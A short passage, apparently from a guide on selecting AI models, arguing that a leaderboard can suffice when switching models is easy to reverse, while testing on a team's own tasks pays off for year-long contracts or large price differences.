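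A leaderboard may also be enough for the final choice when a mistake is easy to reverse. If switching models means changing one setting, a team can pick a leading model that it can afford, watch its failures and its bill for a few weeks, and switch if either is worse than expected. Testing models on the team's own tasks is worth the engineers' time when the choice commits the team to a year's contract, or when two candidates differ widely in price and the team needs to know how much better the more expensive one performs.
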